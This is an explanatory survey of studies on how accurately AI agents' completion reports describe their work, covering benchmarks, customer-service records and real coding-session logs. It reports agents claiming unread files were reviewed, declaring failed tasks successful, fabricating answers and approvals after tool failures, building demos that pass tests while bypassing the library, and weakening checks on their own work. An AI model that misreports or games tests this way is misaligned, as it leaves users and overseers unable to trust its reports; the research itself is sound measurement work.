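A company could measure ownership in an afternoon by picking 50 of its agents and scripts at random, calling the person listed as the owner of each, and asking what it does and how to stop it. The share who could answer would be more informative than the share of agents and scripts with a listed owner.

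No published study appears to have tested whether naming an owner for an agent reduces harm. Comparing companies that name owners with those that don't would be misleading, because the companies that do probably also test more carefully. A large company could run a fairer test by having randomly chosen teams name owners six months before the rest, then comparing the number and length of failures in the two groups.

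Such a test might well show that having an owner shortens failures more than it reduces their number. An owner of the merge script might not have heard about the partner's file in time to prevent the first deletion, but could have switched the script off the next morning, before it ran again.

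## Controlled tests of agents' completion reports

Whoever ends up owning the merge script will probably start with the agent's completion report, because it is much faster to read than the code. Several research groups have tested how accurate such reports are. They give an agent a task, keep the full transcript, and compare the report with what the agent did or the result it produced.

These comparisons can expose two different errors. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's transcript shows it did not do. A false success is a claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows it is not. An agent that reads 50 of 200 files and reports reading all of them has overclaimed, even if its conclusions are right. If an agent carries out every step it describes but refunds the wrong customer, its claim that the task is complete is a false success but not an overclaim.

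### Reviews that agents left unfinished

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on OverclaimBench, a suite of five long review tasks. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service, review a company's cloud infrastructure, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, check 240 mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's work from 519 backlog documents. Each prompt also required the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

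All the tasks were feasible, since nothing was broken or missing and the files for each task fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models. Those eight ran in their makers' command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. This gave a total of 1,140 runs.

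Smyth and colleagues used a lenient test of whether an agent had looked at a file. They counted a file as touched if any of the agent's tools returned even one line found only in that file, so a single search result could be enough. Even by this standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

In 409 of those 774 runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review. In another 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in the remaining 152 it admitted the gap. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. These 622 runs are 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 54.6% of all 1,140 runs.

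| Model | Runs | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
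| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model.

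It is debatable whether reports like that belong in the headline figure, since an agent can reasonably search a large codebase without opening every file. If only explicit false claims count, the figure is 52.8% of the incomplete reviews and 35.9% of all runs. The ranking also changes, because Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews but didn't mention the gap in 54. Still, the prompt asked each agent to describe its scope, so failing to mention 85 unopened files is hard to excuse.

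Software checked which files each agent had touched, but another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the claims in each report. Smyth and colleagues had it judge the 774 incomplete runs eight times each, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were over whether a report made a false claim or only failed to mention the unfinished work. This shows that the judge was consistent, but it could still have made the same mistakes each time.

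The figures shouldn't be applied to ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims, and a request to fix one function gives an agent much less to skip. Records of everyday sessions, covered next, show much lower rates. The retailer's request was closer to the benchmark, since updating every program that calls a shared function means searching a lot of mostly irrelevant code. The scenarios were also developed mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

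### Splitting the work among subagents

An agent can hand parts of a review to subagents, other agents that it starts and directs. This should help with long tasks, so Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six of the models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the rest.

Reviews improved when the agents used subagents. On average, the agents touched 97.3% of the files, up from 86.9% when they worked alone, and reported 69.6% of the defects planted by the researchers, up from 49.9%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but 93.8% of the 195 were misleading, compared with 80.7% of the 342.

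Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage without improving honesty. That is fair, but a company also cares about the total number of misleading reports. From their figures, 276 of the 600 solo reviews were misleading (46.0%), against 183 of the 600 with subagents (30.5%), so the company would have received about a third fewer with subagents.

The higher rate among incomplete reviews may also be partly due to which reviews remained. An agent that skipped 400 files would almost certainly notice, but it might not know if its subagents missed three. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the capabilities and safety document published with the model) that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

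### Defects that the reports missed

A false claim to have read everything would matter less if the unread files were unimportant. To test whether they were, Smyth and colleagues planted 15 defects across the five tasks, including a disabled fraud alarm and a payments function that checked permission for only the first account in a batch.

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
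| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Didn't mention unread files | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admitted unread files | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file (58.2 ÷ 32.4). The misses came mostly from unread lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tools' output, and only 1.8% when they had not. The false claim didn't cause the misses, but it hid them from the user.

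Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof-checking task, where defects were hard to spot. An honest report therefore doesn't mean the review was thorough, but a user who reads it knows to have the agent finish the review or to read the rest themselves.

Agents that touched every file still missed nearly a third of the defects. Some had seen only a few lines of each file, and others read the faulty passage without noticing the fault. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof to certify, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved the proof. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and filled in the usual version instead of checking the one on the page. If so, the error would be hard for anyone checking reports to catch, because the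 transcript would show that the agent had read the file.

### Claims of success after a failed task

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared each agent's closing message with the final state of the database rather than with the transcript. The data were published records from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. This comparison would reveal, for example, an agent telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it.

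Of 9,876 conversations, 1,730 ended in failure. The agent claimed success in 616 of those failures (35.6%) and acknowledged the problem in 753; the rest were ambiguous. False successes made up only 6.2% of all conversations, but they are the failures a company is least likely to hear about before a customer notices a problem, such as a missing refund.

The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Advani found that this reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

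False successes made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. A customer whose phone still has no signal is unlikely to accept that the agent has fixed it. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because only one setting allowed such checks and it produced just 15 false successes.

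He sorted the closing messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot", and people who checked 200 of them agreed with 91.5% of the labels. As a further check, he used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, where agents record success or failure in a database field. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). The rate ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder.

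The 75.8% figure applies only to failed runs, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of all success reports were false. Advani left out two agent designs that recorded success whenever they finished, along with 3,120 runs that recorded nothing. The models are also old (the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo), and the field allowed only "success" or "fail", so an agent couldn't report that it had done most of the job.

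### Reports that admit failure

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the harder job of building or improving other agents to a customer's written requirements. They gave each coding agent a few example cases to practise on, then tested the finished agent on cases the coding agent had not seen. For two of the three kinds of task, they also compared the coding agents' final reports with the files, the transcripts and the feedback the coding agents had received.

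Of the 61 final reports, 40 said the work was complete, and the records contradicted nine of those. The other 21 admitted partial completion or failure, and none of them were contradicted.

In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. In another, Qwen3.6 said that its web-research agent was complete and all its citations worked, although in the previous round's feedback both practice cases had very low scores and no matching citations.

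This asymmetry suggests a user can rely on an admission of failure much more than on a claim of success. If an agent says it didn't check the import program, the user should believe it and look there first, but a claim that it updated every caller still needs checking. A report that admits one gap may also leave out others, so an admission isn't a reason to trust the rest of the report.

Twenty-one admissions are too few to show how reliable admissions are. Even if 13% of all admissions were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors about one time in twenty. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is a little stronger. If the nine contradictions had fallen at random among the 61 reports, all nine would have landed among the 40 claims of completion less than 2% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the reports came from only five models working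 on the same tasks. The difference may also arise because reports that admit failure usually make fewer claims that the records could contradict.

The 31 uncontradicted claims of completion don't prove that the work was good either. Wang and colleagues didn't count a report as wrong just because the product failed on the unseen cases, and most of the products did badly. Agents built from scratch averaged 11.2 points out of 100. A coding agent could accurately report that its practice cases had passed and still deliver a product that did very badly on the unseen ones.

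### When all the tests pass

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) shows in more detail how this can happen. The three researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and tested GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They gave the agent a working data table written for React, a framework for building web pages, and asked for the same table as a library (a package of code that other programs can use) for another framework, Angular. The instructions explicitly asked for reusable parts.

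A suite of 222 tests checked whether the new table behaved like the old one. The tests had to click on a real page, so they ran against a small demo application that was supposed to use the library. In six of the 18 runs, the agent never saw the tests. Each of those six runs produced a genuine but unfinished library, which passed between 148 and 189 of the tests when the researchers ran them later.

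In the other 12 runs, the agent could run the tests as it worked but couldn't see their code. It ran them in 11 of these runs, and all 11 results passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of the 11, the demo used its own code for at least one major function, such as sorting or selecting rows, and the matching part of the library was either missing or unused.

In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent's work passed all 222 tests, and the agent reported delivering services for selecting, sorting and resizing. The services existed, but the demo never called them. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the library's resizing code with code that did nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same to a library Claude had built, 12 of the 29 failed.

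In that run, the agent could have truthfully reported that 222 tests had passed, yet a customer who installed the library would have received code for three main functions that no test had run. That code might have worked, but the tests did not check it. In another GPT-5.5 run, the agent produced only a single file of 1,758 lines instead of a library, and still reported that it had implemented the table with sorting, selection and resizing.

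The tests for the retailer's merge script had a simpler flaw. They ran the right code but never gave it a blank key. A reader who sees that all tests pass therefore needs to know which code the tests ran and which inputs they used, but completion reports usually include neither.

Ma and colleagues studied one task and two models, so their results don't show how common the problem is. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in all five runs in which it used the tests, even when the prompt described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Claude Opus 4.7 built a working library in all three runs with that warning, but bypassed parts of the library in two of the three runs without it. The warning may have helped, but with only three runs in each condition, the difference could easily be chance.

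### Tasks that no agent could complete

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents report that they couldn't finish a task. They used 200 tasks with broken tools, irrelevant files or documents that did not exist, and ran 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

When the tool for reading a file was broken, the agents did not disclose the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In one case, an agent searched for the dose of a drug, recorded that it had found none, and then gave a specific number. When the user asked for a document that did not exist, the agents made up a file and passed it off as the download in 45% of cases.

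Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition covers any report that makes the work look more successful than it was, whether or not there was any intention to deceive. Many of the tasks also demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which could leave little room for honesty. When the researchers removed that demand for three of the models, the share of answers that failed to mention the problem fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. A company that makes its agents fill in a form with no space for "I could not do this" is partly responsible for the answers it gets.

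Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problems also helped. For the same three models, the share of misleading answers fell from 64–83% to 25–50%.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports a much larger effect from a smaller change. Its agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that named a failure state for the agent to report cut the rate about tenfold. The rate depended mainly on whether the tool's response marked the call as failed. Agents that were told of the failure reported it honestly, and most fabrication occurred when agents had to infer it.

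The two studies are hard to fully reconcile, because the broken tools used by Guo and colleagues did return error messages and the agents often ignored them. The studies used different models and tasks, and an error in ordinary text may be easier to overlook than one in a dedicated status field. Either way, a company can easily make its tools mark failures clearly and tell its agents what to write when one occurs. This would probably help less with long reviews like those in OverclaimBench, where no tool fails and the agent stops reading.

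### Whether newer models do better

Stronger models generally finish more of the work. In OverclaimBench, Claude Fable 5 touched every file in 47 of 100 runs, compared with 25 for the less capable Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6-sol did so in 41, compared with 22 for the smaller GPT-5.6-luna. As a result, Fable 5 produced 40 misleading reports, compared with 62 for Sonnet 5, and GPT-5.6-sol produced 56, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6-luna. However, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B finished more often than GPT-5.6-sol.

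In the experiment with subagents, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of model capability on the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading, in either the Claude or the GPT family. A more capable model may therefore produce fewer false reports mainly because it leaves less work unfinished.

Model makers treat false completion reports as a problem. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. Neither Smyth and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so their results don't show whether these newer models report more accurately. A company that adopts one of them could test it by asking it to review 200 files and comparing its report with the transcript.

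### What might cause overclaiming

Researchers' most common explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. Suppose two agents each read 74 of 240 proofs. One reports reading 74, and the other reports reading all 240. A grader who sees only the reports will probably prefer the second. If training then reinforces whatever earned the higher score, the model learns to claim completion, which takes much less work than reading the other 166 proofs. Researchers call this specification gaming, because the model satisfies the measure of success without achieving the intended result.

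Smyth and colleagues also suggest that the training tasks may have been short enough for the model to always finish them. Claiming to be done and being done would then have earned the same reward. Training could therefore have taught the model to claim completion, and nobody would have noticed until it met a task too long to finish. This would be an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later.

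Both explanations are conjectures about these models, and Smyth and colleagues say that testing them was beyond the scope of their work. Letting graders see the whole transcript would help with the first problem, but the second would also require longer training tasks on which some agents stop early.

Some evidence supports the first explanation for at least one older model. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that agents cheated more on its hardest tasks, as one would expect if models claim success when real success is hard to achieve. In Advani's AppWorld results, however, false claims of success among failed runs were most common on the easiest tasks (88.2%) and least common on the hardest (70.1%). These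 figures cover only failed runs by older models, so they don't refute the idea, but they make it harder to accept as a general rule.

Guo and colleagues propose two causes: training favours answers that look helpful and complete, and agents treat tool errors as minor glitches. The first is as speculative as the theories above. The second has better support, because *Fabrication After Tool Failure* links the rate of fabrication to how clearly the tool signals its failure. This explains what triggers a false report but not why the model invents the missing value.

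Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI has already tried to remedy this by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Guo and colleagues think such training probably explains why GPT-5 never concealed that a requested document did not exist. But GPT-5 still failed to disclose a broken file reader in 62.5% of cases, and the later GPT-5.6 models misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. One possible reason is that the training taught the models to recognise impossible tasks, whereas an agent that kept reading could have finished every review in OverclaimBench.

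## Completion reports in real work sessions

Researchers chose the tasks in the controlled tests, often because they were long or difficult. Three groups read logs of sessions where developers used agents on their own projects, to see how reliable completion reports are in ordinary work.

All three studies used SWE-chat, a public collection of about 6,000 sessions with more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 agent tool calls (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, *SWE-chat*, 2026). The developers chose to record their sessions and publish the logs with their open-source code. Because the studies share this data, agreement between them is weaker evidence than if each had its own sample.

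### False reports that developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had the largest sample, 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, and developers had exported the other 14,789 with another tool, SpecStory. The sessions ran from September 2024 to April 2026.

The study defined misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when a developer corrects the agent or objects, so it did not count cases where a developer silently fixed the code or threw it away. A language model, GPT-5.4, picked out 29,896 possible episodes of misalignment. On a second reading it rejected almost half of them, often because the agent might have done the work that seemed to be missing outside the log. That left 16,118 episodes. Two people read 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

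In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode could have several labels, and more than a quarter of the false reports also involved a broken instruction, for example when an agent claimed to have met a condition it had not.

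In one session, a developer asked an agent to re-check every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database had no column for the data the code tried to save.

The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, and one session can contain several, so developers objected to a false report in at most 18% of the sessions.

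In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only time and some trust in the agent, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. But Tang and colleagues warn that the low harm depended on developers watching closely. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself in 3%, and the developer had to object in 91%. The study's design exaggerates this contrast, because errors the agent fixed before anyone complained would rarely have counted as episodes.

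### Whether false reports are becoming more common

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes in which developers objected fell by about 0.8 per 100 user messages each month, but false reports made up a growing share of them.

False reports can become rarer even as they make up a growing share of developers' objections, if total objections fall. Suppose objections fall from 10 to 6 per 100 messages while the share about false reports rises from 20% to 25%. Developers would then object to 1.5 false reports per 100 messages instead of 2. The share would also rise if agents just wrote better code, because developers would complain less about faulty code.

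Developers also changed how they used agents. Some run an agent inside a code editor, while others give it commands in a text terminal and tend to delegate larger tasks. Terminal sessions became more common in the later months. False reports appeared in 26.66% of terminal episodes and 20.36% of editor episodes. If those rates stayed constant while terminal episodes grew from 10% to 60% of the total, the share of all episodes with false reports would rise from 21.0% to 24.1%.

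Tang and colleagues tested for this by analysing the two groups separately. The share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant, so the evidence that false reports are becoming a larger part of the problem is weak. The shift to terminals could also explain some of the fall in complaints, since developers objected about 5 times per 100 messages in terminals and 13 times in editors.

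### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined what was wrong with the reports. They call a claim unfaithful if records of the agent's work contradict it or don't support it. They started from 1,221 episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. This gave them 395 disputed claims, and the records were clear enough to classify 339 of them.

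In one of these cases, a user asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server, got the same errors, and complained. The agent then looked at the routine again and found that it skipped any block of text that began with a comment. Every block began with one, so the routine discarded all the SQL statements that would have created the tables.

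Yang and colleagues put this case in their largest category, overstated task success, which covers 235 of the 339 claims (69.3%). The agent had edited the code but had not established that the edit worked. In other cases in this category, the agent said a job was complete when part of it was missing, as in the merge script example, where it reported that it had updated every caller. Agents also promised behaviour that the code didn't deliver. One raised a service's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested only 100.

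Misreported observations account for 45 claims (13.3%). For example, one agent added four items to a list of six, then reported that the list had grown from 6 to 14. The new items existed, but the total was 10.

In another 28 claims (8.3%), the agent had real evidence but applied it to the wrong thing. For example, one agent sent out a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". But the health check had passed on an older version of the code, and the new version had not yet started.

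The remaining category, faulty technical explanations, has 42 claims (12.4%). An agent working on a silent audio player stated as fact that one component produced a stream with no sound in it. Nothing it had observed isolated that component as the cause, so it was presenting a guess as a diagnosis. (The four percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because some claims belong to two categories.)

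These proportions cover only errors that users noticed and agents admitted. Users can easily notice a fix that doesn't work, but they can miss a wrong explanation for years if the program runs. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful claims.

### What it costs to deal with a false claim

Yang and colleagues followed 286 of these cases from the report until the user and the agent stopped working on the problem. On average, this took 4.3 more user turns (a turn is one or more messages in a row) and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent work.

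A few long cases pull up both averages. The median case took three turns and 5.57 minutes, while the longest tenth each took more than 32 minutes. The recorded time leaves out the gaps between an agent's answer and the developer's next message, when the developer might be reading or testing code. It is therefore a poor measure of the developer's own time, which could be much longer.

Some of the work that follows a false completion report would have been needed even if the report had been accurate. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user wanted to update still showed conflicts. An accurate report would have saved the user from having to find the mistake, but someone would still have had to push the changes to the right repository.

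Users were also more annoyed than usual. A model labelled 40.28% of 849 user messages from these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of 849 messages from other sessions. The figure was still 30.71% without each user's first complaint. Some of this annoyance was probably about software that still didn't work rather than the report.

A company can't estimate its total loss from false reports by multiplying 12.71 minutes by the number it expects, because that average covers only cases that users noticed during the session. A false claim that nobody notices causes no loss that day but may cause a far larger one later, as the retailer found when the merge script deleted 2,999 records.

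### How often a report contains an unfaithful claim

To measure how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate sample that didn't depend on complaints. They picked 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and looked for one complete report in each. They excluded sessions without a usable report, texts that weren't about work, and texts they couldn't settle, which left 435 reports. One researcher labeled each report by comparing it with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels.

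They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of those, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. With a sample this size, chance alone could move the overall figure by four or five percentage points either way.

Most individual claims were accurate. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from these reports, and its published error rates imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. A report with six claims has six chances to include an unfaithful one, so the share of reports with at least one unfaithful claim is bound to be higher than the share of claims that are unfaithful.

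The 37.24% also includes both minor and more serious unfaithful claims. One agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls, but the list had a "Load more" button. A user would notice that within seconds. Other claims, such as a false statement that a fix is live, could lead someone to close an incident too early.

### Severe cases

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the AI research organisation Transluce studied about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from its own staff's use of coding agents. It measured "overselling", which occurs when an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was materially better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports. A case counted only if the accurate picture was available to the agent at the time. Transluce separated minor cases from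 serious ones.

A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences, such as an untested change going live under a false assurance, or if the behaviour was flagrant. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against the verdict in every case Opus 5 had called severe, to filter out false alarms.

In the severe cases, agents claimed that a code review had passed before it finished, or invented approval from a person. One agent was supposed to interview a user about a product's design and write down the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 blank replies. The agent made up a choice for each one and saved them all in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The user had never seen the questions and was confused, and the agent then admitted inventing the decisions. No lasting harm followed, but the judge still counted the case as severe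 because the answers had no basis.

In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent couldn't see it. Its guess was reasonable, since it had written the link and the update had gone live, but it had not verified that the link worked.

Transluce judged 4,788 SWE-chat sessions for overselling and found some in 34.7% of them and a severe case in 1.8%, or about 86 sessions. In 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 5.7% and 0.1%. The study's headline figure of about 2% therefore applies to SWE-chat, and the severe rate across both sources is closer to 1%.

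The cause of this difference is unclear. Transluce's staff may give their agents different tasks or clearer instructions, or use different models. Because overselling was six times as common in one group of sessions as in the other, a company can't assume that either rate applies to its own developers.

### Why 37%, 22.58% and 2% don't conflict

Each of these percentages is a share of something different.

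| Study | What it counted | Out of | Rate | Practical question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 435 sampled reports | 37.24% | Can I accept this report without checking it? |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes that involved a false report | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | 22.58% | How many of my developers' complaints are about false reports? |
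| Transluce | Sessions with severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% | How often will a session need a serious investigation? |

The report on the merge script could count toward one study's figure but not another's. Yang and colleagues would probably have counted the report as unfaithful, because the agent said it had updated every caller after searching only one folder. Tang and colleagues would have missed it, since the developer never objected. Transluce would probably have called it overselling but not severe, because the harm came months after the session and Transluce's judge ignored consequences that the transcript didn't show.

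If a company ran 1,000 sessions with one report each and all the same rates applied, about 372 reports would contain an unfaithful claim, and about 18 sessions would contain severe overselling. Developers would object to a false report in at most 177 sessions. More than half of the unfaithful reports would therefore draw no objection, though some of their errors would be too small to mention and developers might discover others after the session.

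Transluce's broader figure for SWE-chat, 34.7%, is close to the 37.24% that Yang and colleagues found. This is mildly reassuring, because one study relied on a model's judgement and the other on people's. But the match is partly a coincidence, because Transluce looked at everything the agent told the user during a session, which should raise its figure, and ignored claims too trivial to mislead anyone, which should lower it.

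### Comparison with the controlled tests

Agents misled users more often in the hardest controlled tests than in these sessions. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues found that 54.6% of all reviews and 80.4% of unfinished reviews were misleading. The 54.6% figure is the one to compare with a rate for all reports.

Task size explains much of the difference, but the studies also count different failures against an agent. Smyth and colleagues checked only what agents reported, or left out, about unread files. Yang and colleagues checked every kind of claim about the work, including numbers and explanations, but counted only claims that were wrong or unsupported. An agent that skipped 85 files without mentioning it, and made no false statement, would have failed Smyth and colleagues' benchmark but passed Yang and colleagues' test.

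In Advani's customer-service results, false claims of success made up 35.6% of failures but only 6.2% of all conversations, so the 35.6% is not directly comparable to the very similar rate in real coding reports. Advani also counted only false claims that the whole task had succeeded. A report that correctly said the task was done but gave the wrong number of files would not have counted.

Smyth and colleagues also say that models may behave differently when they suspect a test. If agents overclaim more when they think nobody is checking, the benchmark understates the problem. The lower rates in real sessions don't rule this out, because the tasks were so different. Researchers would have to give agents the same task in a test and in ordinary work to find out.

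### What the logs leave out

Developers who publish their sessions are unusual in that they tend to adopt new tools early and mostly work on open-source projects. The logs contain no private company code and may also be missing abandoned sessions. A few people can also account for a large share of the rarest cases. Transluce separately measured how often agents weakened the checks on their own work, and one user's sessions contained almost half of the severe cases.

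Models did most of the labeling in two of the three studies. Tang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat their analysis of 500 sessions. It found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4, so their totals don't depend heavily on one model. Both models could still make the same mistakes. Advani found that AI judges often take a confident closing message as evidence that a task succeeded, and a judge that does this would miss some of the reports these studies were looking for. Yang and colleagues relied more on people, but they don't claim that their 37.24% rate applies to all of SWE-chat.

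None of the studies can count errors that left no sign in the log, such as the merge script's untested handling of blank keys. Transluce also found it hard to detect what agents left out, because the judge had to search the whole transcript for something that wasn't there.

The models in the data are no longer the newest. The sessions that Tang and colleagues studied ended in April 2026, and 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce checked for overselling used Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 oversold in 17.4% of its sessions, half the rate of Opus 4.6. But that figure comes from only 46 sessions, and Transluce warns that developers gave different models different work. The newer Claude and GPT models in OverclaimBench still produced many misleading reports, so there is little reason to assume the problem has gone away.

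## How agent-written code is reviewed and repaired

A false completion report does less harm if a reviewer catches the mistake before the merge, or if somebody repairs the code soon afterwards. Repositories partly record these reviews and repairs, and researchers have also asked developers what they do, but the two kinds of evidence don't match very well.

### How much review agents' pull requests get

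In open-source projects, most pull requests that agents help to write get little visible attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person and an AI together drew no review or comment from anyone except the person who opened them. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite Duma and colleagues, who found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests.

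*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that, on average, agents' pull requests merge faster than people's, but those from four of the five agents studied receive more comments. The higher comment counts are compatible with the previous study's results, because a few long discussions can raise an average. If eight of ten pull requests get no comments and the other two get 15 each, the average is three, which is higher than if all ten get two. Quick merges don't prove that reviewers were careless, since people may give agents smaller and better-defined tasks.

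*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull requests, and the rate for human-written code dropped to about the rate for AI-written code. Reviewers may be paying less attention, as the study suggests, or they may be leaving routine comments to automated reviewers. AI-written pull requests were also typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a formal human review. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a small number of prolific people probably account for it.

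Someone may still have read an agent's code when no review is recorded, since a sole maintainer can read every line of a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

### A company that nearly doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

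Pull requests per developer had almost doubled by April 2026, ten months after the announcement, though the announcement itself changed little. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as the developer used it more. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The exact effect of AI is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it.

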